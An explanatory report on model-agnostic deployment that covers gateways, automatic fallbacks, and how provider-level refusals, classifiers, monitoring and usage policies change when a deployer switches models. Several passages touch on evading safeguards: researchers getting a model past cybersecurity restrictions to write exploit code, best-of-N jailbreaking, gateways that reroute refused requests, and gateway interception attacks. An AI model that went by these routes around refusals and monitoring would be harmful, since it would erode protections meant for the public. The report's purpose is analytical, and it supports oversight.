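# Model-agnostic deployment and the loss of provider-specific AI safeguards

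## What is model-agnostic deployment?

Model-agnostic deployment means building a software product on a large language model so that its developers can switch to another model with little work. The product might be a shopping assistant, a coding tool or a system that sorts insurance claims. Its developers rarely train the model themselves. They rent one over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another, and make the model's name a setting in the product. Changing the setting sends the next request to a different model, possibly a rival company's.

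Switching to another company's model affects safety because some protections against misuse are part of the rented model service, not the product that uses it. A company that develops a model may also screen requests, monitor accounts for abuse and prohibit certain uses by contract. When a setting redirects requests to another company, that company's protections, if it has any, replace those of the first.

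Suppose a company that sells laboratory supplies has an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions using a model from provider A. The company also has an account with provider B, so that B's model can answer when A's cannot. Most customers ask harmless biology questions, such as which buffer to use or why a cell culture died. Some of these resemble dangerous questions, because much of the technique for handling a harmless microbe also applies to a harmful one. Occasionally, a question may come from someone who intends harm, and its wording alone may not reveal that intent.

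### The path of a request

A customer might ask why saponin, a soap-like reagent, works best in a salty solution. Laboratories use saponin to break open human cells in a patient's sample so they can remove the human DNA and study the remaining microbes.

The supplies company is the *deployer*, the organisation that builds a model into a product and offers it to users. Along with the customer's question, its application sends the model the earlier turns of the conversation, perhaps some pages from the catalogue, and a *system prompt* containing the deployer's standing instructions (such as "recommend only products we stock"). The deployer can read and change all of this, as well as the model's answer. The customer normally sees only the conversation on the screen.

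Applications often reach models through a *gateway*, which is software or a service that gives the application one common interface to several models. The gateway's *router* chooses which model answers each request. A deployer can run a gateway on its own machines, with software such as LiteLLM, or rent one from a company such as OpenRouter. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both cases the gateway ends the application's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the model, so the whole exchange is in plain text inside the gateway. A dishonest operator could copy passwords out of the traffic or rewrite a command on its way to a coding tool, and the application could not tell the genuine response from a substitute. Xie and colleagues tried four classes of attack on an ordinary gateway and all four succeeded, which shows that such attacks are possible.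 OpenRouter states that it stores no prompts or responses unless the customer opts in or the content looks like child sexual abuse material, but a deployer who rents a gateway has to take such statements largely on trust.

The request then reaches a machine that runs the model. That machine may belong to the *provider*, the company that developed the model and offers it through its own API, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. It may instead belong to a *host*, a company that runs another company's model and sells access to it. Hosts are often cloud platforms, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells this access through its Bedrock service.

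Who can monitor a model's use depends on whether the provider or a host runs it. On its own API, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs that may contain prompts and responses, and uses them to enforce its rules. Anthropic runs automated checks on every user request to its Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 models, covering everything the model reads, including files and search results. When a customer uses a model through a host, the provider may see none of the exchange. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS runs each provider's models in dedicated accounts that the provider cannot access.

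The host then does the monitoring. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's terms and the model providers' terms. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with an exemption for some eligible customers, and its staff may read what the checks flag. Anthropic requires this review for access to the two models, but AWS does the reviewing and does not pass the content on, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The older Claude Opus 4.8 has no such requirement, and AWS keeps nothing from it. So even a deployer who stays with one host and one provider can change the amount of monitoring by switching models.

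The answer returns along the same path, and each party on that path can again filter, record or alter it. OpenRouter labels each response with the name of the model that produced it, so the deployer can find out which model served a customer, provided the gateway reports the name accurately. The customer usually cannot find out unless the deployer shows them.

### One format, different behaviour

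Models are easy to swap because their APIs have become similar. OpenAI's Chat Completions format set an early standard, in which a request is a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. Ding (2026), in *LLM-Rosetta*, compared it with three later formats from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that they differ mostly in syntax. For example, Anthropic's format puts the system prompt in a separate field, while Chat Completions includes it in the list of messages. Ding's software translates between all four formats. It passed all ten of its cross-format tests, and the median conversion takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Argonne National Laboratory uses it in a gateway that gives its researchers access to several providers' models through one interface.

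Google and Anthropic have both made their models usable from programs written for OpenAI's models. Google's *OpenAI compatibility* shows how such a program can use Gemini after changing three lines: the access key, the web address and the model name. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the same three changes and describes the result as a way to try out Claude.

The format standardizes only the structure of messages, and even then some information is lost. Anthropic's compatibility layer silently ignores most unsupported fields, including the one that sets how much effort a model spends on reasoning. It also moves all system messages to the start of the conversation, regardless of where the deployer put them. OpenAI's format has a field for refusals, but Anthropic's layer always leaves it empty, so an application that looks for refusals only in that field will find none. Ding also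 reports that features with no counterpart in the other format, such as Anthropic's controls for reusing stored prompts, are lost when messages are converted.

The bigger difference is between the models themselves. Training gives each one its own way of interpreting instructions, threshold for refusing and style of answering, so two models can behave differently when given the same prompt. Anthropic advises developers who have extensively tuned a prompt for OpenAI's models to consider reworking it for Claude. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, treats model and prompt as coupled, since a new model tested with the old model's prompt may look worse than it is. The supplies company might connect its assistant to provider B in minutes, but finding out whether B's model follows the company's instructions as A's does would take much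 longer.

### Three degrees of interchangeability

Deployers use this freedom to very different extents. Many replace a model once, in a planned migration, and then stay with the new one. Replacement is hard to avoid because providers withdraw old models, on a cycle that *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* puts at roughly twelve months. A planned migration leaves time to compare candidates, rewrite prompts and check what protections the new service has. But in *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, four in five genuine migrations away from retired models came after the old model had stopped working, and the share was larger where the provider had given less notice.

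A standby arrangement keeps a second model ready in case the first one fails. Sending a request to the second model is called a *fallback*. The failure is usually an outage or an overloaded service, but some gateways also treat a refusal as a failure.

A person may decide to make the switch. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, has published its emergency procedure in its *AI Gateway* runbook. An engineer changes a setting and restarts the service, which takes about two to five minutes, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for the normal code change. The runbook's examples move one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Google's cloud to Amazon's. This changes less than switching to a rival's model, because the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay the same.

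Gateways can also make the switch automatically, within a single request. OpenRouter by default moves a request to another company serving the same model, but it moves one to a different model only if the deployer has listed it, because it considers that choice the deployer's. Once the list exists, nobody has to approve each switch. A switch in the middle of a conversation loses part of the history. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* warns that a second provider cannot decrypt the reasoning that the first provider's model produced on earlier turns, so LiteLLM drops that reasoning and the new model reasons afresh. The supplies company has an automatic standby like this, with B's model on its list.

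The greatest degree of interchangeability is a model chosen afresh for every request. OpenRouter offers this as its Auto Router, which works in stages:

1. The router narrows the pool to the models that the deployer's settings allow.
2. A small, fast model rates eleven aspects of the request, among them the kind of task, its difficulty and whether speed matters.
3. The router weighs these ratings against current prices and benchmark results, and picks a model.
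4. It passes the request to one of the companies that serve that model.

The router may switch models between turns of a conversation. It does so sparingly, because the new model has to process the earlier conversation again, which costs money. A deployer can impose safety requirements in the narrowing stage by allowing or excluding particular models. If the deployer sets no such limits, the product's behaviour depends on the whole pool, and OpenRouter evaluates new models for that pool as they come out. The deployer would then learn little from testing the product only once, before launch.

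### Three kinds of safeguard

Switching models affects protections differently depending on where they reside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that combines a safety-trained model with input and output filters and content monitors. Training and filtering are separate layers, and a contract usually covers both.

A *model-level safeguard* is safe behaviour that training has built into the model's weights, so it is present wherever the model runs. For example, if someone asks the supplies company's assistant for help with a biological weapon, A's model itself may write a refusal.

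A *system-level safeguard* runs outside the model and exists only where someone operates it. The usual example is a *classifier*, a separate model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one. When the classifier detects a restricted biology task, the system falls back to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology than Fable 5. Anthropic gave the classifier a safety margin, so it also catches questions that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. At launch it blocked almost all biology. Anthropic retrained it in August 2026, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing.

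Deployers, hosts and gateways can add their own filters, called *guardrails*, that work with any model. OpenAI supplies a toolkit for them, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes in its survey of providers' controls that the application's developers have to write the rules.

A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier can look much the same to a customer, but testers can tell them apart. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports results from 542 expert-written biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. Between two runs, the share of hazardous prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 46% to 74%. All the refusals in the earlier run were soft refusals from the model, while almost all in the later run were blocks at the API. SecureBio infers that Google had added or tightened a layer around the model, which seems the natural interpretation.

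The remaining kind of safeguard is a *contractual rule*, which binds people and companies. The main example is the provider's *usage policy*, which lists what customers may not do with its models. *Beyond Training* counts more than ten categories of harm in Anthropic's policy, including weapons. Contractual rules do not block individual requests but are enforced through possible penalties for breaking them. AWS, for example, may suspend a customer's access to a model or to all of Bedrock.

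When the supplies company's gateway falls back from A's model to B's, all of these change together, because B has its own training, its own classifiers (or none) and its own contract. The saponin question is a real one, and it shows how much this matters to customers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how a researcher who blogs about laboratory work put a longer version of the question to six models through OpenRouter. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered, and a molecular biologist gave the two best reports 85%.

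That is a single question, but SecureBio found a similar gap on its larger set. In early November 2026, Opus 5.5 answered 56.7% of the benign and near-boundary prompts, up from 37.3% a week before, while xAI's Grok 4.7 answered at least 97%. On the hazardous prompts, Opus 5.5 refused about 99% and Grok 4.7 about 80%. These scores record whether a model complied. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper that introduced the prompts, cautions that they do not measure how much real help an answer would give. If A's service behaves like Opus 5.5 and B's like Grok 4.7, switching to B during an outage at A gets more answers for the company's ordinary customers, and also for the rare customer who asks hazardous questions.

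## Why do deployers make models interchangeable, and how often do they switch?

The supplies company has reasons besides an outage at provider A to keep a second model ready. A rival's model may cost less, provider A may retire the model the company uses, or a government may order provider A to withdraw it. Being able to leave may also help the company negotiate with provider A. Each move to another provider changes the safeguards around the product, so how often deployers switch matters for safety.

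### Cheaper models

Providers quote prices per million *tokens*, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared prices on OpenRouter with an index of test results and found that, at almost every level of performance, prices for models at the same level differed by up to a hundredfold. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) at the same level. The gap was still wide in June 2026, when a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). V4 Pro was the weaker model, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

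Model prices have fallen fast, but in 2025 a deployer usually had to change models to benefit. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Weighted by use, the chance of a price change in a given week was 0.9% for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight ones. Switching hosts for a closed model saved almost nothing, because other hosts charged nearly the same price as the provider.

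Prices also fell unevenly. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) fitted curves to 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years and those of mid-priced models every 1.55 years. Prices of the most expensive models showed no clear trend, because new models that reason at length before answering came out at high prices. The halving times are rough, since the curves account for only 19% of the variation among cheap models and 31% among mid-priced ones.

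Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reported in August that average token prices had dropped sharply since mid-May, as leading AI companies cut prices to win back customers. In November Anthropic set the price of Fable 5.2 a fifth below its predecessor's, charging $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for the same amount of output, according to Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*. Existing customers can save money by making the fairly small change to the new model, which gives them one less reason to try a rival.

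### Bargaining, outages and retirement

If providers cut prices because customers can leave, a deployer can gain from interchangeable models without ever switching. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge even when few customers move, because customers could credibly switch. A deployer can credibly switch only if its product would run on the other model, so a connection to that model may be worth its cost even if nobody uses it.

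Customers also have more companies to choose from. Economists measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Du puts the score for rented language models at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, roughly that of a market split equally among five companies. Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%.

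However, some provider features discourage switching. Many providers store prompts that a deployer sends repeatedly and charge less for reusing them, and a deployer that leaves has to build up this discount again elsewhere. Providers also differ in how their models call outside tools. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* notes that such differences can make switching harder even as token prices fall.

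Whether a deployer needs a different model as a backup for outages depends largely on who else runs the same model. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models on OpenRouter had a single supplier in late 2025. Gemini models, for instance, came only from Google, so a deployer using Gemini needed a different model as a backup. A deployer using Claude could move to Amazon, Google or Microsoft and keep the same weights. Open-weight models offered the most choice, with at least ten companies serving each of the 14 most widely hosted. The service may still change when a deployer moves the same model to another host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, estimates what deployers could gain in cost and speed by routing among hosts, but cautions that the estimates do not prove the answers are equally good.

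When a provider retires a model, deployers have to switch whether or not the new model is cheaper. The provider normally gives them an end date, a recommended successor and time to migrate, as C5i's *The Model You Depend on Can Be Switched Off* points out. The successor usually comes from the same provider, so a deployer who accepts it keeps the same contract and much the same monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost two models without any of that preparation.

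### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the order came from the Commerce Department, which used export controls meant to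 protect national security. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity work. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that this was no reason to recall a product. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities.

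Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) calls this outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers who used Fable 5 through a cloud platform waited longer. Mythos 5 returned first to a limited set of American organisations.

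A report from the advisory firm Gartner, *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy*, told chief information officers to pay for backup models at once and to redesign their systems so that they could switch instantly in a crisis. Forrester's *Total Recall* identified who can switch a model off, and with how little warning, as a risk unrelated to what the model can do. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon interviewed, said no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to look at models from outside the United States. Investors seemed to agree. On the following Monday, shares in the Chinese developer Knowledge Atlas, which had just released a new open-weight model, rose by more than 30%.

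The case supports having a backup, but it is weaker evidence for choosing one from a rival provider. A deployer could have moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and stayed under Anthropic's monitoring and usage policy. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, too short for many established products to depend on it. Moving to another host would not have helped, because the cloud platforms lost the models too.

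A second provider helps if an order covers everything one company sells, or if the customer and the provider disagree over terms, as happened before the Pentagon moved away from Claude. An open-weight model on the deployer's own machines gives the most protection, since neither its developer nor a foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. But the developer also cannot monitor how people use that copy or suspend someone who misuses it, so the deployer has to supply any system-level safeguards itself.

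### When a switch pays for itself

A deployer thinking of moving to a cheaper model can compare the saving with the cost of the change. Switching is worthwhile if:

price gap × volume × time > engineering cost + expected quality loss

The price gap is the difference in price per million tokens, the volume is how many million tokens the product uses each month, and the time is how many months the deployer expects to keep the new model. Engineering includes rewriting prompts and adapting the software around the model. The expected quality loss is the cost of worse answers multiplied by the chance of getting them.

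Suppose the supplies company uses 2 billion tokens a month and B's model costs $3 less per million. Switching would save the company 2,000 × $3, or $6,000 a month. If the engineering costs $30,000 and the answers are just as good, the switch pays for itself in five months. But the company may also want to test whether B's service handles hazardous biology questions as safely as A's. If the tests cost another $40,000, the payback period rises to nearly 12 months.

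| Costs the company counts | Total | Payback at 2 billion tokens a month | Payback at 20 billion tokens a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | $30,000 | 5 months | About 2 weeks |
| Engineering and safety retesting | $70,000 | Nearly 12 months | About 5 weeks |

Twelve months is also about how long a model lasts before its provider retires it, so the company might barely recover its costs before having to migrate again. The price gap may also narrow in the meantime. If it halved every 1.55 years, Du's estimate for mid-priced models, the company would need about 15 months to recover the full $70,000.

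Retesting after a model switch costs roughly the same for a small product as for a large one, but the savings from switching grow with use. A company with ten times the traffic could recover the cost of the same tests within weeks. Small deployers therefore have the strongest financial reason to skip retesting.

The calculation also leaves out harm to third parties. "Quality loss" here means a loss to the deployer, such as customers who leave because the answers got worse. If the assistant helped someone produce a dangerous microbe, most of the people who fell ill would have no connection with the company. Economists call such harm to people outside a transaction an *externality*. The company would bear only the part of the harm that reached it, for example through a lawsuit or bad publicity.

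Judging by SecureBio's November results, switching from a service like Opus 5.5 to one like Grok 4.7 would make the assistant about 20 times as likely to comply with a hazardous request, yet the company's calculation could stay the same. The $40,000 of testing also mostly protects outsiders, so a deployer that considers only its own costs will tend to leave it out of the calculation and use the five-month figure.

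Deployers do weigh wrongful refusals. A scientist who cannot get an answer about saponin may complain or buy from another supplier, and the company will notice. It is much less likely to hear about a harmful answer, because the person who asked for it got what they wanted. This also puts safer models at a disadvantage, since a deployer who switches to a service with better safeguards earns nothing from the harm those safeguards prevent.

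### The growth of routing

Gateways reduce the engineering work needed to switch models, and their use has grown quickly. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenRouter had more than a million users in April 2025, and Mills puts the figure at 8 million by May 2026. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, with the deal due to close within weeks. The companies did not disclose the price, but SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) cites press reports ranging from above $7 billion to above $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion a few months earlier, according to Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026). Meta is reportedly developing a competitor called Switchboard.

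When it announced the deal, Stripe said OpenRouter chooses a model for each request based on task complexity, price, speed and reliability. Stripe did not include safety among these criteria, but a deployer can limit which models the router may choose.

OpenRouter's customers have also changed which models they use. For most of 2025, closed models handled between 60% and 75% of the tokens on the platform. Mills reported that by late August 2026, the five most used models were all open-weight. OpenAI and Google each had one model in the top ten, and Anthropic had none.

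Mills attributes the routing boom to worries about cost, which fits the price gap between open-weight and closed models. The rankings don't show how many customers left Anthropic, because OpenRouter ranks models by tokens. At June's list prices, one output token from Fable 5 cost as much as 14 from V4 Pro. Some of the traffic on cheap models may also be new work that nobody would have paid to run on a more expensive one. The trend began before the June withdrawal, since Chinese developers already had the four most used models in the week when Anthropic disabled Fable 5.

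### Evidence from usage data

Three studies have used OpenRouter's data to examine how customers choose among models. Fradkin followed daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025, when three major models came out. Customers adopted each one within weeks, but they did not always give up a rival's model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, while use of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta did not visibly change. The other two releases, both Gemini models, drew heavy use without an obvious fall in the use of other models. Fradkin warns that other events could have affected the figures, such as a large application joining OpenRouter in the same weeks.

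If that pattern is general, many switches are between models from the same provider. The new model is trained differently, but the contract and the company doing the monitoring stay the same.

Fradkin also found extensive *multi-homing*, the use of several competing suppliers at the same time. Two popular coding applications and two chat applications each sent substantial traffic to models from several companies. But each application's total combines many people's choices, so it cannot be used to determine whether any individual used more than one model.

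Demirer and colleagues, whose study supersedes Fradkin's, used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud to study individual firms. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90% of their traffic to a single model, which the economists interpret as experimentation. The figures are weaker evidence about changes of provider, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time. A firm that used two OpenAI models would count as using more than one model, but any use of Claude it bought directly from Anthropic would not appear in the data.

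Price was only weakly related to how much customers used a model in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This correlation probably understates the effect of price, because better models tend both to cost more and to attract more customers. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z.

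Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using daily price changes to compare companies that serve the same model. A 10% lower price was associated with slightly more than 10% more use. They could not fully separate the effect of price from other influences, but the contrast makes sense, because a customer who changes hosts gets the same weights at a lower price and doesn't have to find out whether a new model is good enough.

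Some users also stay with a model that suits them. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. Later groups of users left faster. The researchers argue that the early users stayed because they had found a model that could do a job no previous model could, and had built their systems around it.

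OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how readily deployers in general change models. Its customers are disproportionately young companies and application developers, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent traffic in Demirer and colleagues' data. These customers have also chosen a service whose main attraction is easy switching. A bank or hospital that buys directly from one provider does not appear in the data.

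### Replacing a model inside a product

For larger companies, the best recent evidence is an October 2026 survey by the technology publication VentureBeat, which Marshall describes. The respondents work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of all respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system (one already in regular use) during the past 12 months while keeping the rest of the application.

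Among respondents whose companies had replaced a model, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort, close to changing a setting. Of all respondents, about 33% reported a replacement that took at least a few weeks, and about 6% reported one that took almost no effort.

While 55% said the new model performed at least as well as the old one, the other 45% said that performance had dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they had gone back to the original model. The calculation above should include a risk like this. If the supplies company faced a 45% chance of $20,000 in extra work, its expected quality loss would be $9,000, which would add six weeks to the payback period.

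VentureBeat's survey did not cover why companies had changed models, whether the new model was cheaper or whether they used a gateway. Its question about changing models included any replacement, even an upgrade to the same provider's next model, so fewer than 47% may have changed provider. The figures on effort exclude companies that considered switching but decided against it, and switching might have taken them more effort.

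Differences in the kind of work help reconcile the survey with the growth of routing. A developer who sends a new, self-contained task to a router has done little to adapt it to any particular model. A product that has run for a year has prompts, tools and tests that engineers adjusted until they worked with one model. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, told VentureBeat that on an open-source coding challenge he would let a small model finish what a larger one had started, but in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

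PayPal moved a shopping agent to a smaller, faster model and *fine-tuned* it, which means training it further on the company's own examples. This improved accuracy, though not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for every new model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document company Box, told VentureBeat that the code around a model affects results more than the choice among today's leading models does. Box therefore tests models and code together.

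Deployers who want a router to choose models for them have to do some of this testing in advance. Tetrate, which sells automatic routing, says its customers try it with one team first and make it the default only if the answers are as good as before and the cost has gone down. That seems a sensible way to check quality and price, but it wouldn't detect a rise in harmful answers.

The two kinds of switching therefore pose different risks. Replacing a model in a product is slow, so engineers have time to check what will happen to its safeguards, although the survey does not show how many do. Routing can change the provider thousands of times a day without anyone looking at the individual switches, so its safety depends on the checks someone made when adding each model to the list.

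### Switching because of refusals

Wrongful refusals give deployers a reason to leave a cautious provider, but there is little evidence on how often they leave for that reason. VentureBeat did not ask about motives. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of prompts or answers, so they could not see whether a refusal came before a switch of model.

Fortune (2026) reported strong criticism of Fable 5's limits on AI research in the week of the model's release, including from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged in its June statement that many users found the model's safeguards too broad. It also wrote that keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it does to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, "carries real costs for us with customers". This is useful evidence because a company has little reason to invent such a problem,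 but Anthropic did not say how many customers it had lost.

The founder of TrustedRouter, a routing company, told Mills that people were moving to his service because they disliked what Anthropic was becoming. He has a product to sell, and the article presents his remark as part of a wider concern about sharing company data with AI developers. Neither he nor Mills mentions refusals.

Some customers may prefer a provider with stronger protections. Demirer and colleagues suggest that concerns about privacy, reputation and customer support could help explain why closed models kept most of the market in 2025 despite costing far more than open ones. They did not test this, and a deployer who pays extra for privacy may not care whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A gateway operator could get better evidence by measuring how often customers change models soon after a refusal, and whether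 the refused requests were harmless.

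## Which safeguards belong to the provider, and which travel with the model?

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5, its counterpart for approved partners, in having additional safeguards, particularly for biology and cybersecurity. A model can lose safeguards like these when its provider or host changes.

The supplies company could leave provider A's own service by renting A's model from another host, switching to provider B, or running an open-weight model on its own machines. The table shows how each move affects five safeguards.

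| Safeguard | Where it runs | Same model, another host | Another provider | Open-weight model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the model's weights | Kept | Replaced by B's training | Replaced by the new model's training, which fine-tuning can remove |
| Input and output classifiers | On the provider's or host's servers | Kept for Claude; depends on the terms for other models | Replaced by B's, if B has any | Lost |
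| Abuse monitoring and data retention | In the provider's or host's account systems | May pass to the host, or shrink | Starts again with no history | Lost |
| Trusted access for vetted customers | In the provider's account systems | May need fresh approval | Needs a new application | Not needed |
| Adjustable content filters | On the provider's or host's servers | Replaced by the new host's | Replaced by B's, with other defaults | Lost |

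"Lost" means that nobody operates the safeguard unless the deployer builds a replacement.

### Trained refusals

The deployer's software receives a trained refusal as an ordinary reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this from a classifier block, which carries the label "refusal", and from a failed input check, which produces an error. A deployer can therefore count classifier blocks automatically, but has to examine the text of the replies to find trained refusals.

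Trained refusals move with the weights, even onto the deployer's own machines. *Beyond Training* concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it can persist. If someone fine-tuned an open-weight model to comply with every request, a cloud platform's filters could still block some of its answers, but those filters would be absent if the model ran on the deployer's own machines.

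### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with classifiers that can decline a request, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1. When a classifier blocks a request, the response usually names one of five categories. The last column of this table is a judgement based on Anthropic's descriptions.

| Category | What it covers | Charged if blocked before any output? | Whom it mainly protects |
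|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploit development and similar work | No | The public |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods and other biological harm | Yes | The public |
| frontier_llm | Work that could help develop competing AI models | Yes | Anthropic |
| reasoning_extraction | Attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes | Mainly Anthropic |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No | Mainly the public |

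The frontier_llm category enforces a restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms. On Opus 5.5, it covers a small set of tasks, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. A deployer who leaves Anthropic also loses this classifier, but losing it does not make the public less safe. Anthropic's description mentions only competition, though someone might argue that slowing the development of powerful AI has safety benefits.

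Anthropic groups reasoning_extraction blocks under *distillation*, which means training one model on the output of another. Distillation is mostly a commercial concern, although a copied model might also lack the original's safeguards. The number of classifiers lost in a switch is therefore a poor measure of how much safety a deployer has lost.

When Anthropic blocks a request, it returns 200, the status code web services use to report success, with the stop reason "refusal". If the block comes before any output, the response contains no answer. Monitoring software that counts errors will miss these blocks, so the supplies company's dashboard could show a healthy service while its customers were getting blank replies. Anthropic therefore advises deployers to track refusals separately. A block can also come partway through an answer, in which case the deployer should discard the partial answer.

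Anthropic changes this system often. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the system had only three categories when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, and Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before any output. Anthropic now charges for these early blocks in three categories, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose the categories in which it had measured few false positives as of September.

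That finding may surprise a laboratory supplier, since Opus 5.5 refused many of SecureBio's benign and near-boundary prompts. Both findings can be true because most of Anthropic's traffic probably has nothing to do with biology. A company whose users often ask about cell cultures should expect more wrongful blocks than Anthropic's average customer, and may have to pay for them.

A deployer can also get different classifiers by switching between Anthropic's models. For biology, Opus 5 has safeguards similar to those of the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable 5's, which catch requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design that could serve good or bad ends. This is consistent with Opus 5 answering the saponin question and Opus 5.5 refusing it. Upgrading to a newer model from the same provider can make the supplies company's assistant less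 useful, even if nobody at the company changes a safety setting.

Anthropic matches its safeguards to each model's abilities, so the danger of losing a strict classifier depends on how capable the replacement model is. If provider B's model is much worse at biology than provider A's, an unscreened answer from it may give an attacker little help. But if it is as capable as A's, the company still has the same hazard without the classifier's protection.

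The classifiers also apply when Claude runs on other hosts. AWS's *Anthropic* describes the same refusal label on Bedrock, and under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the real-time classifiers apply to all traffic to its Fable models. Anthropic can insist on this because no other company can run its models without its agreement. The developer of an open-weight model has far less control over the companies that host it.

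Provider B may have its own classifiers, but they won't necessarily work the same way. OpenAI, for example, runs extra automated checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests. According to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a response may take longer than usual while a check runs, and may not appear if the check fails.

### Account monitoring and data retention

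Some misuse shows up only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. A classifier that judges each variation separately may miss the pattern, so a monitor has to keep the requests long enough to compare them. Anthropic says it stores Fable and Mythos traffic for this reason and to detect state espionage and data extortion.

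OpenAI monitors requests and sorts them by risk. A customer organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The deployer may not know of a problem until the first warning arrives.

Each provider sets its own rules on how long it keeps data:

- OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Customers need its approval to have their prompts and answers left out, and those who get it become responsible for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies.
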